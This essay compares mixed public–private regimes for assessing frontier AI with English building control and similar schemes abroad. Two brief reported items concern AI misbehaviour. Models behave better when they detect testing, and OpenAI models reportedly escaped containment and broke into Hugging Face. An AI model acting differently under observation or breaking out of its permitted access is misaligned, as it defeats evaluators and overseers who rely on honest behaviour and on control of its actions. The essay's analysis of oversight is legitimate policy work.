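# Regulating private assessors and public evaluators of AI systems under one set of rules

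## What private assessors and public evaluators do, and ways to combine them

A mixed system of AI assessment is a legal regime in which public evaluators and private assessors both carry out recognised checks on AI developers and their systems. Public evaluators are government bodies that test or audit systems themselves. Private assessors are private organisations, some for profit and some not. A supervising regulator, also a public body, licenses the assessors, checks their work and can remove them. Evaluators and assessors are on an equal footing when those who do the same work have the same standards, duties, powers, liability and oversight.

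Arrangements of this kind are common outside AI. Since the 1980s, builders in England have been able to choose between the local council and a private inspector for most work. Government institutes and private groups both test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, but nobody has combined them in this way. They mostly test on terms agreed with the developers. No law yet requires third-party evaluation, according to NPR's autumn 2026 report *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

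### Evaluation, audit, certification, accreditation and licence

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Evaluators typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. When OpenAI gave the nonprofit SecureBio its Astra model before release, SecureBio tested the model's biology capabilities this way. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make such measurements informative outside the test's specific settings. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly notice when they are being tested and behave better as a result.

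An audit checks whether a developer has followed a stated rule or its own safety framework, the document in which a company sets out which dangers it will look for and what it will do about them. If a developer promises to watch for models that break into outside computer systems, an auditor would read the logs and talk to the staff to find out whether the monitoring ran. A developer can pass an audit with a dangerous model if it fully followed a weak framework. Journalists and companies often call audits evaluations too.

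Certification is a written statement that a product or organisation meets a named standard. BSI, the British standards body, certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. The certificate covers the company's governance, and a buyer can learn little from it about how any one model performs.

An accreditation body confirms that an assessor is competent to do a defined type of work. The Dutch Accreditation Council has accredited DEKRA, a German inspection company, to assess three categories of biometric AI, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

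A licence goes further by permitting an assessor to carry out assessments that the law recognises, and the supervising regulator can withdraw it. The nearest European equivalent is designation as a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has named to certify products under EU law. In October 2026, BSI launched an assessment of high-risk biometric systems that follows the procedure in the EU's AI Act, but it did not yet have its designation. A company that passes has therefore prepared for the formal assessment without having undergone it. DEKRA, though accredited, had not announced a designation either.

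American bills and state laws use the term independent verification organisation (IVO) for a private assessor that government has licensed or designated. Licensing these assessors is separate from licensing AI models, which is more contested. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that President Trump's June 2026 executive order on frontier models expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing such models.

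### Who assesses advanced AI at the end of 2026

Most public evaluators are scientific offices without the power to compel anyone. Christina Knight told Lawfare that of the ten AI safety institutes or similar government offices she counted worldwide, only the EU AI Office was a regulator.

The UK AI Security Institute has the most money. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts its annual budget at about £66 million and says the government gave it £240 million in 2025. Ministers pledged another £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute tests the most powerful models before release, but the US government blocked access for testers abroad. It has only recently resumed work on frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping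 New AI Security Plans*. The British government's announcement, reproduced in WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), says the new evaluations followed work with developers and the US government. A British statute might not have helped much, because the block came from the government of the country where the leading developers are based.

The American counterpart is far smaller, receiving $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. It is a unit of the Commerce Department, formerly called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and was recently asked to report informally to a White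 House office. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to put the centre into law, which implies that it had no statute of its own at the time.

CAISSI takes part in the government's testing of new models under the June executive order. The order asks, but does not require, developers to submit their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the detailed framework is confidential and that neither the government nor the developers have to publish the results or say whether a company took part.

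The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has by far the strongest legal position. The AI Act allows it to evaluate general-purpose models, request access to them and appoint independent experts to evaluate them on the Commission's behalf. The position of private evaluators under the Act is less clear. NPR reports that the Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that the Act's code of practice sets out scenarios in which independent assessment is required. Both can be right because the code is voluntary. Companies that sign it take on that commitment, while others have to show by other means that they comply with the Act.

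METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit, is the best-known private assessor. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments raised over six months, according to CNBC (2026). That figure is only loosely comparable with CAISSI's $10 million, since donors may spread commitments over several years, but money for evaluation in the United States is not concentrated in the public body. Apollo Research and Transluce are also small specialist groups. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, estimated that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

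None of these groups can require a developer to give them access to a model. METR works by invitation, as when OpenAI enlisted two METR employees and a contractor to help establish how OpenAI models had escaped containment and broken into the developer platform Hugging Face. Invited evaluators may get little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to evaluate Astra, and SecureBio cut the scope of its work but then received only four. AEF-1, a voluntary set of minimum conditions that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that 10 to 14 days' notice before a release is common.

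Evaluators also need access to staff who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information.

Larger firms have begun to enter the field. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would embed evaluators from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and give them access like that of employees. Outside evaluators have usually had less access, but the firm also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's products. Anthropic conceded that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Certification and inspection companies such as BSI, DEKRA, SGS and TÜV SÜD mostly check finished products,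 technical documents and management systems, with whatever access the customer seeking the certificate provides.

The most prominent promise about outside assessors is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it commits the companies to four layers of control: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The external auditor or evaluator is to assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the text reprinted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry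 Leaders* (2026). This describes an audit, and the wording does not oblige a company to let outsiders measure what its models can do.

The accord creates no legal duty. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out that it carries no penalties and does not require companies to publish audit results. Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other," according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). On 3 December, the companies agreed with the administration to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company would therefore pick its auditor a month before the standards are due.

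### Four ways to combine the two sides

In the simplest design, the law requires an assessment and lets the developer choose between a private assessor and a public evaluator. Competition should keep both quick, and a queue at the public body need not hold up a release. The danger is that developers will look for the softest assessor. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, compares this with the bond-rating business before 2008, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted (*'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, a CalMatters story on Jefferson Public Radio). American practice in 2026 already resembles this design, except that developers may also skip assessment altogether.

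A second design splits the work by risk. Public evaluators take the assessments where an error could kill many people or where the tester needs secret information, and private assessors take the rest. The June order reserves one such area for government. Security agencies measure models' advanced cyber capabilities in a classified process, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold for special treatment. The AI Act instead divides the work by type of system, with notified bodies assessing certain high-risk products and the AI Office assessing general-purpose models. Under either split, someone has to sort models before they have been fully tested, and mistakes at that stage are hard for outsiders to see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to the American version because the same official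 sets the standard and judges which models meet it, so nobody with the relevant expertise is in a position to catch an error.

Private assessors can also do all the assessing while a public body supervises. Under Fathom's proposal for IVOs, government would license the organisations and authorise them to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, takes up the idea. Versions of this design differ in who makes the final decision. If the assessor's finding is final, the process is faster, but the supervisor has to catch bad findings afterwards. Under the Federation of American Scientists' proposal, federally funded research centres such as those at MITRE and MIT would assess models against the classified standard, and government agencies would give the final authorisation. That adds a step, and it works only if the agencies employ people who understand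 a technical report well enough to challenge it.

Finally, the public body can act as last-resort provider, which means it must take over when no private assessor will or can do the work. In a field this small, every competent assessor may have ties to the developer, or the only willing one may lose its licence halfway through. An assessor offered four days to do the work might reasonably refuse. These assessments would arrive without warning and would probably include the most awkward cases, so the public body would need skilled staff with time to spare, which is hard to defend in a budget. CAISSI, on $10 million a year, looks poorly placed to do this for several frontier developers at once.

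A law can combine these designs. It might reserve the gravest tests for public evaluators, leave the rest to licensed assessors under supervision, and name a last-resort provider for the assessors' share. Public and private bodies can also share tools without sharing assessments. For example, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the AI company Scale published DualChem in October 2026 through a partnership with CAISSI. DualChem is a test of chemistry risks meant to help government agencies judge models.

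### The parts of equal footing

Whichever design a government picks, "the same rules for both sides" consists of seven separate demands, and a law can meet some without meeting all of them.

| Part | What equality requires | How a law could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry tests | The same proof of competence for the same work | Exempting civil servants from the examination |
| Standards | The same methods and pass marks | Keeping the public side's tests secret |
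| Powers | The same right to see models, records and staff, for as long | A statutory right for one side, a contract for the other |
| Duties to report | The same findings go to the same authority by the same deadline | Letting public evaluators keep a dangerous result to themselves |
| Liability | The same claim for anyone harmed by a careless assessment | Immunity for the state, compulsory insurance for firms |
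| Fees | Charges that cover the same costs | Paying the public side's overheads out of taxes |
| Oversight | One regulator inspects both and can stop either | A ministry that inspects its own evaluators |

OpenAI, for example, submitted its Astra model to the US government's review and also gave it to SecureBio, a private assessor. Neither had the legal power to compel OpenAI to hand over anything. The government asks for up to 30 days under its framework, while SecureBio had four business days. SecureBio was more open in its reporting, since it published the conditions it had worked under, while the government's standards and results can stay secret.

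Differences like these between private assessors and public evaluators matter most where the developer chooses its assessor, because each gives the developer a reason to prefer one type over the other. If private assessors had to report a dangerous finding within a day and public evaluators did not, a developer with something to hide would go to the public evaluator. Some differences are justified, though, since no government will give classified weapons tests to every licensed firm. The law can reserve those tests for public evaluators, so that developers cannot use the difference to pick an assessor.

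## Public and private building control in England, 1984 to 2026

Builders in England can choose a private firm instead of the local council to check their work, but the council must take over if the firm drops out. Builders of tall flats, hospitals and care homes lost that choice in 2023, when a national regulator began checking those buildings. English building control therefore combines free choice for most builders, a separate checker for riskier buildings and a provider of last resort, and parts of this system have run for four decades. In May 2026 a government-appointed panel advised ministers to end the choice for all other builders too.

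### What building control checks

Building control checks that building work meets the Building Regulations, England's minimum standards for areas such as structure, fire safety, drainage and access. An inspector reads the plans, decides which stages of the work to visit, presses the builder to fix breaches and issues a certificate at the end. The certificate means that the inspector took reasonable steps to make sure the work complied, but it does not guarantee compliance. Inspectors do not supervise workmanship or look for every defect. Legal responsibility stays with the client, designers and contractors, as the Building Control Independent Panel (2026) stresses in the review that ministers commissioned after the Grenfell Tower fire.

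Most of the regulations describe the result a building has to achieve and leave the method open, so inspectors have to use their judgement. That makes it hard for outsiders to spot a lenient inspector. A builder who wants an easy check and an inspector who wants the builder's next job can both accept a certificate that nobody else tests.

### From one private inspector to about 80

The Building Act 1984 first let private organisations compete with councils for building control work. Ministers wanted greater efficiency and more choice for builders, but they left enforcement with the councils. In 1986 they approved the National House Building Council (NHBC), a provider of warranties for new homes, as the only private inspector. Others in the industry objected to the monopoly, and in 1997 a new register allowed more firms to qualify. The Panel counts around 80 private firms today.

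Private firms grew by offering speed and flexibility while council budgets shrank. In 2012 and 2013, the government dropped several of the stages at which builders had to notify the council so that an inspector could visit. The number of visits became largely discretionary, and a client could look for an inspector who planned fewer. Registered gas and electrical installers could already certify their own work under regulators who reassess them, and the government extended self-certification to other trades, where oversight was uneven. The Panel links bad self-certified work, for example on insulation, to serious illness and deaths.

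The Building Safety Act 2022 followed the June 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower, a council-owned block in west London, which killed 72 people. The Act created the Building Safety Regulator, which is the only building control authority for higher-risk buildings, meaning those that are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high and either contain two or more homes or are a hospital or care home. The regulator also supervises the councils and private firms that check all other buildings.

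Under the Act, individual inspectors must prove their competence and register in a class that limits the work they may do. Private firms must also register and follow separate professional conduct rules. The UK government's *Operational standards rules* require councils and private firms alike to give each task to a competent person and to concentrate on the most serious risks. The regulator can investigate either, according to the UK government's *Building control bodies*. By 2024, England had moved a good way towards equal footing on standards and oversight, but much less on fees and powers.

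### One job through the private route

Suppose a homeowner hires a private firm to check a two-storey extension. Before work starts, the firm gives the council an initial notice, which describes the project and puts the firm in charge of checking it. The council has five working days to reject the notice on grounds set out in regulations. If the council does nothing, the law treats the notice as accepted. Representatives of council service heads told the housing ministry that many notices are accepted this way because nobody has time to look at them, according to MHCLG's *Building control* (2025), a consultation on charges. Councils receive no fee for checking notices.

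Nobody has to approve the plans, but the homeowner can ask the firm for a plans certificate. Some do, because it limits the council's power to take enforcement action later over work that follows the certified plans. A homeowner who chose the council could also avoid plan approval for an extension by using a short form called a building notice. The two routes differ more for larger projects. If fire safety law covers the building, a council has to approve full plans and has five weeks to do so, while a private firm does not have to approve plans. MHCLG's *Plan approval requirements for new builds and fire safety order buildings* (2026) asks inspectors whether this difference drives clients away from councils, which suggests that the ministry did not know.

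The firm then decides when to visit. If its inspector finds foundations that are too shallow, the firm can tell the builder to correct them, but it cannot order the work to stop. If the builder refuses, the firm's remaining formal step is to cancel the initial notice, which transfers the job to the council and loses the firm its client. If the firm is satisfied with the finished work, it sends the council a final certificate. The council has ten working days to reject the certificate, and if it does not respond, it is again treated as having accepted.

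### Reversion to the council

Reversion is the legal process that returns a job to the council when the private firm cannot or will not continue. It starts with a cancellation notice. The UK government wrote *Building control practice guidance* for customers of PWC Building Control Services, a private firm that went into liquidation in 2024. Under this guidance, customers have seven days to move to another private firm, after which the job goes to the council automatically. PWC's administrator cannot sign the final certificate.

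A new private firm also has to be willing and eligible to take over a job. Lancaster City Council warns that a job with an unresolved contravention notice from the old firm cannot move to a new one and must go to the council. This stops a builder in dispute with an inspector from avoiding the notice by switching firms, but it also means that councils will receive some of the worst jobs.

The council then has to work out what the private firm had already checked. It can ask the owner for plans and other information, and if the records are poor it may have to reassess work that has since been covered, such as foundations. The homeowner pays the council a fee for this in addition to the private firm's charges. Official advice has varied on whether building can continue in the meantime. Under the 2024 guidance, work could not continue until a new firm or the council had taken charge. A year later,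 the government told ordinary customers of another failed firm that work could continue as long as they arranged inspections.

That firm was Assent, one of the largest in the country. *Building control giant Assent ceases trading* (Morby, 2025) reports that it stopped trading at the start of November 2025. On 6 November a court ordered Assent and the two registered companies through which it worked to be wound up, according to the UK government's *Assent Building Control Compliance Limited* (2025). Those companies cancelled all their live projects. Kirklees Council's *Statement about Assent Building Control Ltd* puts the number in its area at more than 180.

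Geoff Wilkinson, who runs a construction consultancy, argued that even private firms with spare capacity could take on few of these jobs in seven days, and that 30 days would be a more sensible minimum. The trade magazine Building, which reported his comments, also noted that two other private firms had collapsed in 2024. When another firm, Corporate Approved Inspectors, left the market, about 250 ordinary projects needed a new inspector, according to the UK government's *Corporate Approved Inspectors Limited*.

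When Assent failed, it was still checking some tall buildings begun under the old rules. These passed to the Building Safety Regulator, and their owners had to stop work and apply for approval before restarting. Housing Today's *Building control firm’s collapse sparks jump in ‘transitional cases’* reports that the regulator's load of such cases rose to 43. Assent had also been supplying inspectors for the regulator's own assessments, so the state still depended on private staff even though clients could no longer choose who checked higher-risk buildings.

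The cause of Assent's failure is less clear than the Panel suggests. The Panel cites "some evidence" that private firms underprice work and inspect it too little, partly because they can hand problems to councils, and it gives Assent as an example of the result. Assent's last accounts, for 2023, show turnover down nearly 60% to £2.8 million, which the company attributed to an operational restructuring. Its pre-tax loss had narrowed from £1.4 million to £354,000. Morby reported that Assent was also understood to be facing several damages claims. The Official Receiver, the public official who handles such liquidations, undertook to investigate the cause, according to the Insolvency Service's *Assent Building Compliance Ltd and associated companies* (2025). Underpricing may well have contributed, but the Panel published no figures on Assent's fees or inspections that would show it.

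### What the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found

The public inquiry into the fire published its final report in September 2024. It found that clients, contractors and even architects on major projects mostly treated building control as a source of advice, and that many inspectors saw their job the same way. These inspectors preferred helping applicants get proposals approved to enforcing the rules rigorously. The inquiry named commercial interests as one cause. Private inspectors needed to win and keep customers, which conflicted with their duty to the public, and council departments faced a similar conflict because they competed with private inspectors. The Building Control Independent Panel (2025) began its work with a problem statement that sets out these findings.

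The inspectors at Grenfell Tower worked for the Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea. The Inquiry found that they did not properly examine the design or the choice of cladding, and that the council's building control department bore considerable responsibility for the building's dangerous condition when the refurbishment ended. MHCLG recounts that the surveyor in charge was overworked and poorly trained, and had little understanding of the risks of the panels. The council had drastically cut staffing. The Panel identifies another conflict of interest, which arises when a council enforces the rules on a large building project that it leads.

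The disaster that prompted the review was therefore a failure of public building control. It is good evidence that a public inspector can miss or excuse a lethal defect, but it cannot show that private inspectors do worse. Taking away the client's choice of inspector would not by itself have given that surveyor more time or training.

The Inquiry asked the government to appoint an independent panel to consider whether bodies with a commercial interest should carry out building control at all, and whether a national authority should take over all of it. The Inquiry did not itself recommend a new structure.

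### The Panel's diagnosis

Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer who had led an earlier review of building regulations and fire safety, chaired the five-member panel. It met monthly from April 2025 to March 2026, held a four-week call for evidence, and visited inspectors around the country. The panel argued that nobody designing a system from scratch would let the people being regulated choose their regulator.

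The Panel found the system too fragmented. Its report counts close to 250 council building control authorities in the body and about 300 in the summary. *Building Safety Regulator insight* (2026), a research summary from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives around 400 organisations across the public and private sectors. Shared council services may explain some of the difference, but the lack of an agreed count is an awkward starting point for reforming oversight.

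There are also too few inspectors. Citing the regulator's data, the Panel puts the shortage at around 2,000 and expects 1,500 inspectors to retire by 2035. It does not explain how the regulator estimated the number needed. The trend is clear, though, because inspectors have been ageing for years. In a survey for 2012–13, 24% of the average building control body's staff were over 55, according to the *Annual Report and Analysis of Building Control Performance Indicators* (2014) by BCPSAG, the advisory group that then monitored the sector's standards.

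Much of the Panel's complaint concerns rules that treat the two sides differently:

| Matter | Council | Private firm |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Can charge only for a list of functions from 2010, which leaves out enforcement and the first hour of advice | Sets its own prices |
| Plans | Has to approve them for buildings under fire safety law | Certifies them only if the client asks |
| Breaches | Can order a builder to comply or stop, and can prosecute | Has to hand the job to the council for formal action |
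| Abandoned jobs | Has to take them over | Has no such duty |
| Salaries | Local government pay scales | Market rates |
| Conflict of interest | Competes for clients and checks the council's own projects | Depends on the client for its income |

These differences reinforce one another. Private firms can offer a low price for a few visits, and councils that want the work feel pressure to match it. Councils also have to use money other than the fees they charge to pay for enforcement and for checking private firms' notices. Most of the few councils that publish their building control accounts run growing deficits, according to MHCLG. The UK government reports that a few councils have announced on their websites that they cannot handle new applications. Even a council that makes money on building control may spend it on other services, and the inspectors it trains may leave for better-paid private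 jobs a few years later.

Enforcement suffers most. The Panel heard that some private firms delay formal action to protect their relationship with a client. The council then receives the dispute late, about a site it has never visited, and may lack the lawyers or the will to pursue it. The Panel describes formal enforcement as rare on all sides.

### Levelling the two sides in the near term

Several of the Panel's 21 recommendations would apply while clients can still choose between council and private building control. The Panel wants one process for applications, notices and approvals, whichever route a builder takes. MHCLG had already proposed part of this in April 2026. Councils would have to approve full plans for all new homes, and private firms would have to issue plans certificates for new homes and for buildings under fire safety law. MHCLG reasonably argued that if it tightened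 only the council route, builders might move to private firms to avoid the stricter rules.

Under the proposal, a private firm could still issue its plans certificate at any time before the final certificate, when the building might be nearly finished. Councils must decide by a deadline, although builders can start work before the council decides. The ministry chose this timing to avoid delaying housebuilding. It may be a fair compromise, but it is weaker than applying the same rule to private firms and councils.

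The Panel also asks ministers to consider compulsory inspections at fixed stages for common types of building. The likely stages are foundations, drainage, key structural points, fire protection and completion. Firms could then no longer win jobs by offering to skip these inspections. This looks like the most useful of the near-term measures, because it limits how far competition can reduce inspection work and doesn't depend on anyone detecting lenient inspectors. However, it would require more inspectors than the country has.

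The Panel recommends that councils recover the full cost of their legal functions, including enforcement. In a consultation that closed in January 2026, MHCLG had proposed that councils charge private firms for checking notices and certificates. A council that missed the deadline for a decision would have to refund the fee, which would give it a financial reason to check the document.

Private firms would also gain the power to issue compliance notices and stop notices, but only public bodies could prosecute. At present, a firm that takes formal action over a breach loses the job. With the new powers, it could stop work on the site and keep the job. The Panel expects this to reduce the incentive to avoid formal action. It probably would, but the firm would still be acting against the client that pays its fee, and that client could choose a more lenient inspector for its next project.

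Finally, the Panel wants better performance data. Councils and private firms report to the regulator under the operational standards rules. The UK government's *Operational standards rules monitoring arrangements* (2025) lists 43 numbered items, many of which measure procedure, such as how many internal audits a body completed. Inspectors told the Panel that the system was costly and confusing, and the Panel found the resulting data too inconsistent to guide the regulator. It recommends at most 20 indicators, such as whether inspections were sufficient, what they found and what enforcement followed.

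### Ending the client's choice

In the long term, the Panel would replace council building control authorities with fewer, larger public bodies that are independent of the councils. Each would receive every application in its area, including those for public projects, and use competence, capacity and risk to decide who inspects the work (independent assignment). During a transition, clients could state a preference, but the public body would make the final decision.

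The Panel considered letting the new bodies carry out inspections as well as assign them, but preferred to keep them out of ordinary inspection work because a body that assigns jobs might favour its own staff. Private firms and council-owned companies would continue to inspect, while the public body would check the initial application, take enforcement action, issue the completion certificate and act as the provider of last resort. The Panel thus answers the Inquiry's question about commercial interests by keeping private inspectors but removing their power to win clients and sign off the result.

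The Building Safety Regulator makes decisions on higher-risk buildings while overseeing the rest of the system, and it has struggled to find time for oversight. The Panel sees this as a problem and suggests that ministers consider moving those decisions to a separate national body, though it does not recommend a national authority for all building control. The planned Single Construction Regulator, which is due to absorb the Building Safety Regulator, could then concentrate on oversight and on helping with difficult enforcement cases.

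The Panel thinks the regulator's existing data could be used to automate most decisions about whether to grant a client's preference, but elsewhere in its report it describes much of the performance data as incomplete, inconsistent and often unreliable. An automatic system that used those figures could send work to the firms that are best at filling in returns, even if their work is no better.

NHBC and the councils' organisation, LABC, offer building control together with warranties on new homes. An inspector whose organisation will have to pay for defects has a reason to find them, which few other arrangements provide. Critics told the Panel that warranty income also subsidises cheap building control and that combined inspections provide too little challenge. The Panel saw no objection in principle to selling the two together if better rules dealt with these concerns. Independent assignment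 could break the link between inspection and warranty, but the Panel only briefly suggested that the new bodies might check that a warranty is in place.

### How much of this anyone has measured

Much of the Panel's evidence is testimony. It heard about extensions that inspectors visited only at completion, missing structural defects, and about small commercial projects with no meaningful oversight. It does not report how common these cases were or whether councils or private firms were responsible. It calls enforcement rare without giving the number of notices or prosecutions. Inspectors' testimony is still useful because they know things that reports to regulators leave out. But many inspectors work for competing organisations and stand to gain if their competitors look bad.

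The most direct way to compare the two routes would be to re-inspect a random sample of finished buildings from each, using inspectors who don't know who signed them off. The Panel cites no such study. The 2012–13 survey of 82 councils and 59 private inspectors is of little help. It found about one complaint for every 268 applications, but the returns were unaudited and only about 24% of councils took part. Complaints are also a poor guide to safety, because a client whose inspector approves everything has little reason to complain.

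By March 2025, the Building Safety Regulator's inspections of councils and private firms had found a "significant amount" of non-compliance with the operational standards rules, including trainee inspectors who did restricted work without proper supervision. The regulator had also received more than 250 concerns about professional standards and opened over 120 formal investigations, according to its presentation *Regulation of the Building Control Profession* (2025). The presentation does not separate councils from private firms. The inspections look at how an organisation runs, so a well-organised firm could pass while approving bad buildings.

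The limited evidence comparing private firms with councils mildly favours the firms. In HSE's research, the regulator's auditors found private firms generally better prepared for inspection and quicker to respond, while councils were short of staff. The study covered 38 building control bodies, all of which had volunteered, and measured their readiness for an audit.

The Panel submitted its report in March 2026, shortly before better data was due. Since February 2026, councils and private firms have had to report how many breaches they find in that month each year, and the first returns were due by the end of April. Even these numbers will be hard to interpret, because a high count could mean bad builders or a careful inspector.

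Higher-risk buildings offer some evidence, mainly about speed, of what happens when clients can no longer choose between public and private control. In November 2025, firms were waiting an average of 43 weeks for approval to start construction, and 48 in London. The British Safety Council's *Building safety in practice* reports that median times for new buildings have since fallen from 35–40 weeks to 22. By 1 August 2026 the regulator was approving 82% of applications, according to FIA's *Gateway 2 Approvals Rise to 82% Reports Building Safety Regulator* (2026). The early delays cannot be attributed to the loss of choice alone, because a new regulator was applying stricter rules at the same time. They do show that a single public route can cause long waits when it opens without enough staff. The figures do not measure whether the buildings are safer.

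The Panel had promised in its 2025 problem statement to look more closely at safeguards in other countries with mixed systems, but its final report contains no such comparison. The report also contains no estimate of the cost of the new public bodies, although the Panel accepts that its plans add layers of oversight.

The Panel's recommendations are therefore unevenly supported. The law establishes that councils cannot charge for some of their duties and that private firms cannot stop dangerous work, so neither point needs a study of defects. The case for ending client choice depends more on reasoning about incentives, which the Inquiry's findings support. That reasoning is plausible, and waiting for perfect data would mean accepting bad inspections in the meantime. But the Panel has not shown how much harm client choice causes beyond the harm from too few inspectors and too few required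 visits, and those problems would persist in any new organisation that took over the work.

### Replies and decisions since May 2026

LABC, which represents council building control teams, replied that the report reinforced the importance of its training, which has provided qualifications and courses to more than 2,500 council surveyors and technicians. It said it looked forward to building on the Panel's principles with colleagues in both sectors. SOCOTEC, a private building control firm, republished the government's response on its website in August without taking a position on it.

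The government published that response on the same day as the Panel's report. According to the UK government's *Building Control Independent Panel report* (2026), it accepted the overall diagnosis and promised to analyse the recommendations further and consult where needed. The text in SOCOTEC's *Building Control Independent Panel* (2026) shows that ministers also accepted the Panel's five principles, the first of which is that commercial incentives should not influence regulatory decisions. They did not commit to ending the client's choice of building control body, and could try to meet that principle through compulsory inspections and stronger supervision instead.

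The government's firmest commitments are on staff and money. It is putting £55 million over three years into building control capacity, including £5 million for trials of joint working in areas with a lot of housebuilding and too few inspectors. A wider £70 million package, which also covers fire engineers, is expected to provide up to 700 more registered inspectors, according to the UK government's *£70m funding to address building safety professional shortages*. That many would fill about a third of the gap the Panel reported, before any retirements. The government also intends to let councils recover more of their costs and aims to introduce new regulations later in 2026, according to SOCOTEC's *Recent consultation*.

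Larger changes will take longer. In July the government confirmed that it would legislate for the Single Construction Regulator, but it does not expect to start putting the regulator in place before 2028, according to Mondaq's *Government Responds To Single Construction Regulator Consultation* (2026). The government also repeated its support for the Panel's principles and said it would develop the policy further.

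On 9 October a Liberal Democrat MP, Lisa Smart, asked how well inspections were making builders comply with the rules on drainage connections. Florence Eshalomi answered for the ministry on 20 October that it had made no specific assessment, though officials were now taking steps towards one. She added that the government would respond in full to the Panel's recommendations "in due course" (UK Parliament, *Sewers*, 2026).

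## Private building control in other countries

Other countries have made different choices from England about public and private building control. Scotland leaves inspection to councils. New Zealand let private certifiers in during the 1990s and removed them after thousands of homes leaked. Australia and Japan kept their private inspectors after scandals but added more controls on them. The Netherlands gave private inspectors the job of checking simple new buildings in 2024, and its government has paid researchers to follow the results.

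### Scotland: councils only

Scottish law lets ministers appoint public or private bodies as verifiers, which approve plans and check completed work. So far ministers have appointed only the 32 councils, each for its own area, according to the Scottish Government's *Building standards*. Builders therefore cannot choose their verifier. The council also holds the enforcement powers, so it can act on a breach its inspectors find without referring it to another organisation. The owner or developer certifies that the finished work complies, and the council accepts or rejects the certificate.

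*Building standards* (2026), the Scottish Government's operating framework for verifiers, explains that ministers must consider a verifier's qualifications, competence, impartiality and accountability to the public before appointing it. A good private firm could meet the first three tests, but the fourth probably favours councils.

Appointments also expire, and the current ones last six years, until 30 April 2029, according to the Scottish Government's *Building standards verification services*. Aberdeen City Council previously held a three-year appointment, and the minister who granted it the full six years praised its "significant improvement". Scotland can therefore put some pressure on a public inspector without giving it a competitor. That pressure is limited because ministers who dismissed a council would need a replacement, and only other councils have done the job.

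Private professionals play a smaller role in Scotland. Designing Buildings' *Scottish building standards* describes an optional scheme in which approved certifiers vouch for work that needs a building warrant, while the government keeps the register and regulates the scheme.

Annual reports on the performance and staffing of Scotland's verifiers cannot show whether its buildings are safer than England's, although Scotland looks like the obvious control group.

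### New Zealand: private certifiers come and go

New Zealand's Building Act 1991 let owners hire a private building certifier instead of using the council. A national body, the Building Industry Authority, oversaw the system. Over the following decade, builders put up many homes that let in water and rotted from the inside. In 2002 the Authority asked three people, led by Don Hunn, to find out why.

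For their *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings*, Hunn, Bond and Kernohan (2002) had to consider whether the fault lay in the Act, in the regulations, or in how the Authority and both kinds of inspector, the councils and the certifiers, applied them. The minister responsible said in Scoop's *Building report ‘sobering’ says Minister* (2002) that nobody had yet found a leaking building that complied with the Building Code. He concluded that the difficulty lay less in the Code than in determining when a building met it, which is the inspector's job.

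In passages that Laxon reprinted in the New Zealand Herald, the group found that light-handed control had left the supervisor, the Authority, with too little power for its role. The group wrote that the Authority "needs teeth and needs to show them occasionally". Others had told the group that government intervention was minimalist, and the group asked whether a more rigorous approach under the same law would have caught the leaks earlier. According to the Herald, the last part of the report also found that the industry relied too much on market forces, and that owners who took legal action found it slow and expensive.

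This evidence does not show that private certifiers missed more leaks than councils did. The Overview Group visited affected buildings and met architects, builders, council inspectors, certifiers and consultants. This was a sensible way to learn how walls fail, but it could not give a leak rate for each type of inspector because the group started from buildings that had already leaked.

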